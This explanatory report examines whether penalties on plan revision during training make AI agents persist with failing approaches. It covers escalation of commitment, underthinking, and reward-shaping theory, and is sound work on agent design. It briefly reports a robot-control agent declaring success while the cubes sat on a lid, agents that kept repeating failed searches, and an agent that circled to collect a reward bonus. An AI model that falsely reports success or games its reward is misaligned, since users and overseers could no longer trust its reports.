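# Training penalties on changing course and escalation of commitment in AI agents

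## What escalation of commitment is and how an AI agent could acquire it

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a course of action after the evidence shows that stopping or switching would do better. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it in people since 1976, when Barry Staw published the experiment that started the field. It is closely related to what economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Something similar can happen in an AI agent, which is a system that acts in steps, sees the results and chooses its next action. Today's agents are usually built on language models.

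In one test from *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of manipulation tasks with hidden obstacles, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 had to use a simulated robot arm to sort two red cubes into a red box and two blue cubes into a blue one. A nearly invisible lid covered the blue box. On its first try, the model left both blue cubes on top of the lid and reported success. The researchers then gave a fresh copy of the model the record of that try and told it only that the try had failed. The new copy tried to lower the arm to a height of 4.5 centimetres, but the arm stopped at 6.1. The model attributed this to brushing the front wall of the box, so it moved the cube slightly inward and lowered it again, and the arm stopped at the same height. The model then released the cube and concluded from the camera image that it was on the floor of the box. It used the rest of its budget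 on small sideways adjustments and never moved the lid. Another copy, which the researchers had told about the lid, slid it off and finished the task in 35 movement commands.

Developers train such models partly by scoring their attempts, and a scoring scheme can deduct points, deliberately or by accident, when an agent changes its plan. This penalty might teach an agent to stay with a failing approach for longer than it should. Few researchers have tested this directly by training a language-model agent with an explicit penalty on changing course and then measuring how long it persists. An answer therefore has to rely on related training experiments, fifty years of research on people, and inference where that evidence leaves gaps.

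### When persistence is an error

In *Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry on the management research, Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases in which a person invests further despite objective evidence indicating that continuing is unwise. They acknowledge that putting more resources into a failing investment is the best course in many situations.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. For an agent, it might be forty tool calls or an hour of computing. Suppose an agent has a sunk cost of S. C is the expected value of continuing (expected benefits minus the costs still to come), and A is the expected value of the best alternative, counted in the same way. The alternatives include stopping and doing nothing, which has a value of zero. Continuing leaves an expected final balance of C − S and switching leaves A − S, so the difference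 is C − A whatever the size of S. Persistence is an error when A is greater than C on the evidence available at the time.

Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, give an example of a project that looks like escalation but passes the test. A studio budgets $150 million for a film that it expects to gross $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million to finish, and a half-made film earns nothing. The studio should finish, because from that point finishing is worth 200 − 85 = $115 million and stopping is worth zero. It will still lose $85 million overall, but stopping would lose $200 million. The mistake was the original cost forecast, and a bad final result does not prove that anyone escalated. The answer would change if the studio could put the same $85 million into another film with an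 expected profit above $115 million, so the test must compare finishing with the best alternative, not just with stopping.

Past spending can matter indirectly. If it produced something usable, such as a half-written program that runs, less work remains, which raises C. Past spending can also suggest how large the benefits are. Camerer and Weber point out that when experimenters describe a company that has already invested a great deal, their subjects may reasonably assume that the company had grounds for optimism.

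Another legitimate reason to continue is that the next step may be informative. Camerer and Weber give the example of a restaurant chain that renovates one dining room as a trial. Costs overrun until finishing would cost more than it is worth for that one restaurant. Finishing may still pay, because the chain will learn whether to renovate all the others. Agents constantly face small versions of this choice. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for agents that look things up, one useless search result is weak evidence that the search tool has failed, since a reworded query may succeed.

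This makes escalation hard to establish from the outside. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay sceptical of much of the literature, suggests that the sunk-cost fallacy could be defined as passing over the option with the highest marginal return for one chosen many times before, and argues that many supposed examples in people and animals do not qualify. Escalation is also slightly broader than the sunk-cost fallacy. Camerer and Weber note that it can follow a verbal commitment, before anything has been spent. A long run of failed attempts by an agent suggests escalation, but confirming it requires knowing what else the agent could have done and what that was worth. We know this for the cube-sorting task because the benchmark's designers had checked that a robot with knowledge of the lid could complete it.

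Whether continuing counts as escalation also depends on whose costs and benefits are considered. Camerer and Weber describe a manager who learns midway that a project is bad for the firm. Abandoning it would signal to the board that the manager chose poorly, whereas finishing it delays that judgment and may make the evidence less clear. Continuing is then escalation from the firm's point of view but sensible from the manager's. Similarly, the score used to train an agent can conflict with the interests of the person who later uses it. The agent might behave exactly as the score favoured and still waste the user's time. This report always applies the test using the user's costs and benefits.

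### Goals and methods

The robot's goal was to put blue cubes in the blue box, and its method was to lower them from above. To reach the goal, it had to give up the method, at least until the lid was off. The copy that succeeded was just as persistent about the goal, so calling an agent "persistent" is only informative if we specify whether we mean about the goal or the method.

AI researchers drew the distinction long before language models. Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, describes an agent that starts from an end, lists the alternative means of achieving it, picks the best and commits to it. In this account, commitment gives the agent's reasoning some stability, while a readiness to reconsider lets the agent react when the world changes. But an agent that reconsiders every decision at every step may never carry out a plan.

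Designers of these older systems could program when an agent should drop a commitment. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists several such commitment strategies. A "blindly" committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible, and an "open-minded" agent also drops it if the goal no longer matters to the agent. The "bold" and "cautious" strategies differ in how often the agent stops to reconsider, which depends partly on the resources reconsidering takes. The review criticizes many current language-model agents because their software stores a task without recording why the commitment still holds or what event would justify abandoning it.

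Making an agent quicker to abandon a failed method can make it more persistent in pursuing its goal, and when the goal is out of reach, continually trying new methods is itself escalation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed tool calls, warns that software which suppresses the repetition makes an agent more persistent, because it keeps trying new calls where it would otherwise have got stuck, and that it may do more damage if those calls have side effects.

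Plan revision means replacing part or all of a plan while carrying it out. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point in a line of reasoning or action to try another branch. Both are changes of method that an agent can make without giving up its goal. A penalty on them therefore affects methods first, and whether it also affects how long an agent pursues a hopeless goal is a separate question.

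### How an agent works, and how training shapes it

The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describe the classic agent as running a loop in which it observes the world, updates its internal model of it, decides which intention to pursue next, makes a plan, executes it, and starts again. Choosing what to pursue is a separate step that a programmer can inspect or alter.

A typical language-model agent runs a looser loop. In the question-answering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model writes a line of reasoning, then names one action and its input. It can search for an article, look up the next sentence that contains a keyword, or finish by submitting an answer. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to a transcript. The model reads the whole transcript and writes its next turn, up to a limit of eight actions. No separate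 component decides whether the search is still worthwhile. The agent gives up on searching when the model writes "finish" instead of "search", and the model makes that choice from a transcript that includes every failed search so far.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given any history of what the agent has seen and done. In an agent like this one, the policy is in effect the model, which has billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts.

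Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce a set of example solutions. The examples define normal conduct, including how often it involves changing course. Xie and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned several smaller robot-control models on 511 recorded runs, all of them successful. Runs selected for success can include a robot recovering from a slip, but they exclude any in which it rightly abandons the task.

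Reinforcement learning does without examples. The agent attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training method raises the probability of the actions in high-scoring attempts and lowers it for those in low-scoring ones. A penalty is a deduction from the reward. The simplest scheme is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent completed the task: 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A revision penalty is any part of the training signal that lowers the reward when the agent changes course, whether or not the designers meant it to. With a deduction of c for each of k changes of course, the reward becomes

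R = (1 if completed, otherwise 0) − c × k.

If the penalty c is 0.1 per change of plan, an attempt that completes the task directly scores 1.0, and one that completes it after two changes of plan scores 0.8. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, here 0.9, so the steps of the direct attempt become more likely and those of the other less likely. If both attempts fail, the scores are 0 and −0.2, and training again favours the attempt that never changed its plan. If the changes of plan turn a failure into a success, the scores are 0 and 0.8, and training favours the attempt that changed its plan. How often each case occurs during training influences the agent's switching threshold, which is how strong the evidence of failure must be before it changes course.

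The reward exists only during training. An agent working for a user ordinarily loses no points for changing its plan and has no running score to consult. But it keeps the policy it learned, which may apply a habit from training to tasks where the original reason for the habit is absent. Only experiments can show how far such a habit spreads beyond the training tasks.

### Where persistence might come from

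Language models learn first from a vast body of human writing, which includes many examples of people escalating, such as managers defending troubled projects and characters who decide they have come too far to turn back. A model that has learned to continue such text might continue its own transcript the same way, without anything like the motives psychologists ascribe to people, such as wanting to justify an earlier choice or avoid accepting a loss. *CogBias* (2026) proposes testing language models for human biases, including sunk cost and escalation. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people and models on a scale where zero marks the best possible policy and negative values mean switching too early, and cautions that the human pattern may not be worth imitating. If models escalate because they copy people, they should do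 so before any reinforcement learning, and they should respond to the things that influence people, such as a reminder of how much has already gone into a project.

The source most relevant to this report is a training reward that penalizes changing course. People face a similar penalty. Kelly and Milkman write that people tend to punish decision-makers for inconsistency, and give the example of John Kerry, whose opponents called him a "flip flopper" in the 2004 US presidential election after he updated his views on the Iraq war. Someone who expects that treatment may stick with a decision they know is bad. For agents, the clearest evidence would come from training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with the penalty and one without, and then giving both a failing approach and a better alternative. A difference in persistence between two models from different companies would be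 much weaker evidence, since their training differs in many other ways.

An agent may also judge the evidence correctly and still not change course. Zhang and colleagues print a transcript in which another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, has a search tool that no longer returns anything relevant. The model calls every result irrelevant and recalls a useful fact at its sixth step, but keeps searching until its budget runs out. *Beyond One Path* (2026) reproduces excerpts with a similar mismatch, in which a model's written reasoning raises many candidate ideas while its actions stay within one family of methods. To study this gap, researchers have to record judgment and action separately. Zhang and colleagues copy the conversation, ask the copy whether the last result was useful, and discard the reply so that the question cannot influence what the agent does next. If this gap causes the escalation,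 better information about the failure would help little, because the agent already has it.

These sources can work together. A training penalty for changing course could separate a model's judgment from its actions, because it discourages the model from switching plans but gives it no reason to describe its failures less accurately.

The cube-sorting robot doesn't fit any of the three well. It registered that the arm had stopped short but drew the wrong conclusion, so it had no correct judgment to act on. This kind of misreading can be a symptom of commitment. Kelly and Milkman report that people who have made a choice overweight the evidence for it and underweight the rest. But the misreading can also come from ignorance, and supplying the missing fact can show which it is. The copy that knew about the lid tested for it with an empty gripper and then pushed it aside, which suggests that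 the original failed here more because it didn't know what was wrong than because it was unwilling to switch.

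## When changing course helps an agent and when it hurts

An agent can also fail by dropping good approaches too soon, and a developer who sees this has a sound reason to discourage changes of course. The clearest evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write out a long line of thought before they answer. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "underthinking" for a model's tendency to leave a promising idea half explored and move on to another.

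### Underthinking

Wang and colleagues mainly studied two models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Another language model divided each response into "thoughts", starting a new one wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach. Wrong answers contained 418% more switches between thoughts than right ones, or about five times as many. They were also 225% longer in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so the rate of switching per token was only about 60% higher.

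Problem difficulty could explain that correlation, since the models switched more often on harder problems, and harder problems also produce more wrong answers. A model that can't solve a problem may try one approach after another because none of them works. To find out whether the models were abandoning good ideas or never had any, the researchers showed each thought to two other models, along with the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. They counted a thought as correct if either judge was fully confident that it could. By this measure, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few.

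In one example, a response of 7,681 tokens ran through 25 thoughts. The first recognized that the two given equations resembled ellipses and began to look for their common points, which was a valid approach. The model left it after 411 tokens, tried 24 other thoughts and finally guessed. The researchers' underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after the first correct thought:

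U = average of (1 − F/T) over all wrong answers,

where T is the length of the response in tokens and F is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. The ellipse response scores 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. A response with no correct thought scores zero, because the model had nothing good to abandon. Average scores ran from 37% to 76%, depending on the model and the test, and the stronger model did not always have the lower score.

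The 70% figure is probably too high. When tested on thoughts already known to be good or bad, the judges approved 18% of the bad ones. If such errors were independent, a response with ten bad thoughts and no good ones would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges marked correct. The judges also knew the answer, unlike the model. An idea that looked promising to them may have looked no better than the alternatives without the answer, in which case dropping it was not necessarily a mistake.

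### The thought-switching penalty

Wang and colleagues then intervened, which is better evidence than a correlation. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The thought-switching penalty lowers the scores of tokens that usually begin a new approach:

new score = old score − α, if the token signals a switch and t < Ψ + β,

where t is the current position in the text and Ψ is the position at which the current thought began. All other scores stay the same. The parameter α sets the strength of the penalty and β sets how long it lasts. The researchers settled on α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 divides the odds of "alternatively" against any ordinary token by e³, or about 20, for the first 600 tokens of each thought. After that the model can switch freely, and the next thought starts a new window.

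| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond (science) | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
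| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but most of the gains are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain amounts to fewer than two problems, although each figure averages 32 attempts per problem. Larger drops in switching also didn't consistently bring larger gains. QwQ-32B-Preview improved most on the test where its switching fell least, and it gained only 1.5 points on the science questions, where its switching fell by two thirds. Simply telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

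Increasing the penalty helped only up to a point. On earlier AIME problems used for tuning, a strength of 3 gave 35.2% accuracy with a window of 300 tokens, 39.8% with 600 and 37.1% with 700. At a strength of 20, which effectively bans the listed words, accuracy was highest with the shortest window.

This is a revision penalty in a looser sense than the one in the earlier reward formula. It acts while the model generates text and doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect, unlike a trained habit, ends when someone switches it off. It also lapses after a few hundred tokens, whereas the formula deducts c for each change of plan, however long the agent has already persisted. The experiment does show that some models switch too readily and that making them a little slower to switch can improve their answers.

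### Choosing which thoughts to continue

The penalty applies equally to every switch, including those away from hopeless ideas. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to block only switches away from promising ideas. Its software looks for phrases that signal a switch and sends the abandoned thought to a separate model trained to score partial reasoning. If the score is above 0.7, the software rewinds the text to the point before the switch, inserts a sentence calling the idea promising and urging the original model not to give up easily, and lets that model continue. Otherwise, the switch stands. The software intervenes at most three times per problem.

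The researchers compared SmartSwitch with the thought-switching penalty on a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 28.9% with no intervention, 29.0% with an instruction to explore each idea thoroughly, 31.3% with the penalty and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. The penalty therefore had a modest benefit in another team's test too. On the 2025 problems, intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, lowered accuracy from 20.0% to 18.9%, while intervening only when the scoring model rated the abandoned idea as promising raised it to 36.7%. If those numbers are right, nearly all the benefit comes from identifying which ideas to explore further.

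The SmartSwitch gains may be smaller than reported. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to either 0.69 or 0.71 cut the small model's score from 40.0% to 30.0%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the same change turned a gain of four points into a loss of nine. A real ability to recognize good ideas should not vanish with a change of 0.01. Every SmartSwitch score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 also corresponds to a whole number of problems, which would be unlikely if each were an average over 32 runs, as the paper describes. The results look more like single runs at a threshold that happened to suit the test. Three other scoring models raised accuracy on the 2025 problems by only one to five points.

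### Bold and cautious agents

A mathematics problem doesn't change while the model thinks. Older research on agents examined how often to reconsider a plan when the world keeps changing. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a test world for studying this question, with a simulated robot in an unpredictable environment whose characteristics an experimenter can adjust. Its designers expected the best way of deciding when to deliberate to depend heavily on the environment.

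Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified Tileworld, where chances to score appear and disappear while the agent plans and moves. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better, because the bold ones kept heading for targets that had disappeared.

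Boldness helped because it saved time. If reconsidering took no time or other resources, an agent would lose nothing by checking its plan after every step, provided that it only switched for good reasons. The relevant measure of the world's speed is therefore how much it changes during one round of deliberation. By this measure, a language-model agent editing files that nobody else is touching works in a slow world, but one booking seats on a busy website may not.

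Reconsidering a plan is also different from changing it. A cautious agent may check its plan twenty times and keep it each time. A revision penalty does not apply to those checks, so it reduces deliberation time only if the agent also learns to stop checking.

### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

When something has clearly gone wrong, an agent can still choose how much of the old plan to keep. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared replanning from scratch with adapting the existing plan. Their repair method kept more of the old plan and could produce the new one more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which studies agents that break tasks into smaller tasks, defines stability as the new plan's similarity to the old one.

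Keeping a plan stable has benefits that the agent's own success rate doesn't measure. In a warehouse or a military operation, other people and machines may have arranged their work around the plan. If a person has already checked and approved it, a small repair leaves them less to recheck than a new plan would. An agent that ignores these benefits will revise its plans too much.

Fox and colleagues start from cases in which the old plan no longer fits the world or the goal has changed, so the agent must replace the plan. Their reasoning therefore justifies preferring small changes, but not leaving a broken plan alone. A flat deduction for each change of course ignores the size of the change, so an agent that makes three small repairs would lose three times as much reward as one that throws the whole plan away once.

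### When models revise successfully

The opposing evidence begins with Cui and Ye (2026), *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, which studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that revises its answers without writing anything down. The model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers, and researchers can read the probability it assigns to each answer after every pass. Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-choice questions and tracked these probabilities over 30 passes. When asked how to classify starfish, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

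A case counted as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final choice. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was correcting a superficial first match. The new answer was correct in 52% of backtracks.

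Backtracking may not have caused the higher accuracy, since the questions on which the model backtracked may differ from the others. The breakdown of abandoned answers also lists only wrong options. Either the model never left a correct answer, or Cui and Ye excluded the cases in which it did. If it never did, backtracking could not have hurt accuracy, because it replaced a wrong answer with the right one about half the time and with another wrong one otherwise. In that case, a penalty on switching would have removed benefits without preventing any harm. Switching also took little effort, because the model had taken no action that it would need to undo.

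Web agents usually make a plan before they have seen much of the site. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave language models 104 tasks on live websites. Each model listed subgoals, then tried to carry them out by clicking, typing and searching. GPT-5-nano, the main model in the study, also judged whether each subgoal had succeeded, both in its own attempts and in the other models'. In one run, the agent tried to select a particular amusement park from a menu and failed. It twice clicked the menu open and tried again, but failed both times.

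After repeated failures like these, the software prompted the model to judge whether the original plan could still work. The model then either continued from the last successful step or wrote a new plan. For GPT-5-nano, a single round of this substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed. The new plans resembled human-written plans less than the old ones had, but the agent could carry them out more often, probably because it now had some information about the site. Some of the improvement may come from the additional attempt itself, since the comparison is between results before and after the extra round.

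Replanning did little for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which struggled most with individual steps. 41% of its actions had no effect on the page. A better plan is of limited use to an agent that can't carry it out. Even with human-written plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36% of the tasks.

### Persisting with a goal by changing the method

Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, trained models to keep going after failure, and the models became much more likely to revise. The models answered questions about small details in large images, such as the colour of one person's shoes in a crowd, and could zoom in on up to ten regions before answering. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped improving results on the hard questions, mostly because the models gave up or answered before they had enough evidence.

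Under the new method, when the model gave a wrong answer in training, the software deleted the answer and the reasoning just before it, but kept the record of the regions the model had already examined. It then inserted a one-sentence note that the evidence was not yet decisive and that the model should inspect a different region, and forced another zoom. This continued until the model answered correctly or ran out of budget. Training made the eventual successes more likely and the premature answers less likely. It also taught the model to judge whether to accept an answer or try again, because nobody would tell it the right answer in actual use.

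Accuracy on the hard questions reached 66.0%, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.5% before any training. Forcing the ordinarily trained model to use all its turns gave 52.8%, so more turns alone were not enough. Another method, which gave unsolved problems fresh attempts from scratch during training, reached 59.4%. The difference suggests a record of what has already failed makes the next attempt more useful.

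The researchers also had another model label the behaviour in each run. Successful replanning, in which the agent adjusted its strategy and found something useful, rose from 2.5% of runs before training to 49.1% after. But runs with repeated failed actions also rose, from 3.7% to 45.2%, and runs in which the agent revisited a region without learning anything new rose from 5.1% to 63.2%. Longer runs give more chances for every kind of behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often each occurred per step. Still, wasteful repetition grew even though the reward included a deduction for zooming in on nearly the same region twice. The reward also included a small deduction for extra zooms when the answer was correct, which is a kind of length penalty.

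Sarch and colleagues therefore trained the model both to persist with its goal and to change methods, and as a side effect it sometimes persisted with methods that had failed. The questions about the images had known answers, so it was usually reasonable to keep searching. The experiment doesn't show whether the same training would make a model keep searching for something that isn't there.

### What decides whether switching pays

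Whether an agent should change course depends on the value of continuing, the value of the best alternative, and the loss caused by switching. The studies differ mainly in these values. In the mathematics problems, an early idea was sometimes sound and needed only more work, so the model would have done better to continue. On the websites, the first plan rested on guesses about pages the agent had not yet seen, and a failed click gave it information it could use in a new plan. In the warehouse, even a better plan may not be worth adopting if everyone else must rearrange their work. Some reinforcement-learning researchers represent such losses with a fixed penalty per switch, which is appropriate when the actual loss is about the same each time.

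An agent also has to recognize which situation it is in. A uniform penalty makes it slower to leave good and bad approaches alike, so the effect depends on whether the agent more often gave up too early or persisted too long. A mild penalty helped models that dropped ideas too early. The web agents tended to persist too long. 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a tenth of its failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. None of these studies applied a switching penalty to such an agent, but it would probably do worse if it became even slower to try something else.

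## How a penalty on revision moves the point at which an agent gives up

For a task with known odds, simple arithmetic gives the point at which a penalized agent changes course. As before, C is the expected value of continuing and A is the expected value of the best alternative. An agent that maximizes its reward switches when A is greater than C. A penalty of c on switching lowers the value of the alternative to A − c and leaves C alone, so the agent now switches only when

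A − C > c.

This rule describes the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. Training pushes an agent towards that policy, but the agent may not fully reach it.

### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, devised a game with known odds for training small language models. The agent has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed.

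A normal lock defeats the key k times in a row with probability 0.2^k, and a changed lock does so every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

Suppose the agent has one attempt left and earns a reward of 1 for opening the chest. The key will work with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice when π is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so the agent should switch after two failures. With a penalty of c for switching, the hammer is worth only π − c, and the agent switches when

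π > (0.8 + c) / 1.8.

With a penalty of 0.3, the agent switches only when its belief reaches 0.61. Its belief after two failures is 0.57, so it waits for a third. A penalty of 0.8 puts the threshold at 0.89, and the agent waits for a fourth failure. With a penalty of 1 or more, it never switches, because the penalty cancels the gain from switching even when success is certain.

| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Success with the key | Success with the hammer | Penalty below which the agent switches |
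|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% | switches only for a bonus |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 97% | 2% | 97% | 0.95 |

After two failures, a penalty of 0.3 lowers the agent's chance of success from 57% to 35%. This damage may barely show in the average score. Without a penalty, an agent with three attempts does best by trying the key twice and then the hammer, which opens 96.2% of chests. With the penalty, it tries the key three times and opens 94.2%. The overall success rate falls by only two points, but the rate on changed locks falls from 100% to zero.

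The threshold of 0.44 applies to the last attempt. When several attempts remain and failed attempts don't lower the score, the agent needs to try the hammer only once, and without a penalty for switching it doesn't matter when. Even a tiny penalty makes it better for the agent's score to save the hammer for the last attempt, because the key may work first and the agent would then avoid the penalty. If the user is waiting for the chest to open, the extra attempts with the key waste time.

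The effect also depends on which attempts the penalty applies to. Some training schemes deduct points only from successful attempts. The hammer is then worth π × (1 − c), and the bar is 0.8/(1.8 − c). A penalty of 0.3 sets the bar at 0.53, so the agent still switches after two failures. A penalty of 0.8 delays the switch until the third failure, rather than the fourth as it would if failed attempts were also penalized.

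So far the agent has had no reason to stop trying. Suppose now that each attempt reduces its reward by 0.05, stopping earns zero, and the penalty for switching tools is 1. After four failures, another try with the key is worth about −0.03 and a try with the hammer about −0.08. Stopping is then the agent's best choice, even though the hammer would open the chest 97% of the time. A penalty on changing methods can therefore make an agent abandon a goal too early. If the penalty also applies to stopping, an agent with one or two attempts left does best to use them on the key. With three or more left, trying the key every time would reduce the reward more than switching to the hammer.

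### When a penalty matches a real cost

Suppose switching to the hammer does the user some harm, e, perhaps by denting the chest. The user then wants the agent to switch only when A − C is greater than e, and a penalty equal to e produces that policy. Waiting for the third failure would be correct if the dent were as bad as losing a 30% chance of opening the chest.

If the penalty c is larger than the real cost e, the agent wrongly continues whenever the advantage of switching, A − C, lies between e and c. Each time, the user loses A − C − e, which is at most c − e. If the penalty is smaller than the real cost, the agent sometimes switches when it should have continued.

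Setting the right penalty is difficult because some changes of course do more harm than others. If half of all changes do no harm and the other half do harm equal to 0.6, a flat penalty of 0.3 matches the average but is too high for the first half and too low for the second. A developer can also count the same harm twice. If the reward already deducts for each step, and changing course takes three more steps, a separate penalty for the change should cover only the harm that those three deductions leave out.

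### Rewards that leave the threshold alone

Developers often want to give an agent feedback before the end of a long task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in, called its potential and written Φ. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

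F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, give a short proof for tasks with a fixed maximum length and no discounting, so that γ is 1. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (0 − Φ₂) = −Φ₀.

The intermediate potentials cancel, and the final potential is zero by definition. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount on average and their ranking stays the same.

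In the chest game, a developer could set the potential to 0 while the agent is using the key and −0.3 while it is using the hammer. The agent then loses 0.3 as soon as it switches to the hammer, but gets it back when the game ends, whether or not the chest opens. After two failures, the hammer is still worth 0.57 and the key 0.35, so the agent should switch.

An ordinary revision penalty is not given back in this way, so an agent that goes from the key to the hammer and back loses 0.6 and ends up where it began. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use loops like this to explain the theorem, which says that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged only if they add up to zero around any loop. If the total is positive, an agent may go round the loop for the reward. In one case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead, collecting the same bonus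 repeatedly. If the total is negative, the agent may avoid a detour it needs.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any extra reward without the potential form can change the best policy in some task. Yi and Song give a deliberately simple example in which an agent can either submit its work, which earns 1, or check it, which earns 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking makes checking the better choice. A revision penalty is the same kind of reward with the sign reversed, since it also depends on the type of action and not on what the action achieves. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that penalties for stagnation, which would push an agent towards changing course, also come with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

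Some learning methods keep a running estimate of how valuable each action is. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on these methods as starting them with different estimates. Bad starting estimates can slow learning, but they don't change what the agent is trying to maximize.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, which matters for language-model agents. The potential must be bounded and reach zero at the end, and the shaping must use the same discount as the main reward. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model's predicted output length as a potential, which gives feedback at each token without rewarding short answers for being short. The paper warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if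 the developer updates the predictions while the agent is learning. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which an agent may not have reached if its training stops early.

Potential-based shaping is the wrong tool for a developer who wants an agent to revise less often. If the best policy under the original reward switches after two failures, the best policy under the shaped reward does too. Any reward that makes a later switch optimal changes the task's objective.

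### Repair, replan or abandon

The chest game has only two methods, but an agent with a long plan can also keep part of it. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) works out which response is best after something breaks a plan. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. He derives the results from stated assumptions, with proofs that readers can check, and reports no new experiments on deployed agents.

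In the model, a plan has n remaining actions, and d is the share of them that the agent has to re-examine. This share includes the broken actions and everything that depends on them. The payoffs are

repair = V − q(d) − r(d) − σ × n × m(d)

replan = V − f − σ × n × M

abandon = W.

V is the value of the best plan now available, and W is the value of stopping or handing the problem to a person. A repaired plan is worth q(d) less than the best plan, and making it takes effort r(d). Making a fresh plan takes effort f. Repair changes a share m(d) of the plan, and replanning changes a larger share M. Each changed action causes a loss σ to people or other agents who have arranged their work around the old plan.

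As the damage grows, repair takes more work and its result gets worse, while the value of replanning stays the same. The agent should therefore repair up to some threshold of damage and replan beyond it. Tewari illustrates this with a plan of 30 actions, where V = 40, f = 3, M = 0.8, r(d) = 6d^1.2, q(d) = 8d^1.5 and m(d) = 0.25d. If half the plan is damaged and the stability penalty σ is zero, repair is worth 34.6 and replanning 37. But replanning changes 24 actions and repair fewer than four, so repair is better if σ is above about 0.12 per changed action.

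| Stability price | Best policy with W = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Repair if d is below 0.32, otherwise replan |
| 0.25 | Repair if d is below 0.65, otherwise replan |
| 0.67 | Repair at any level of damage |

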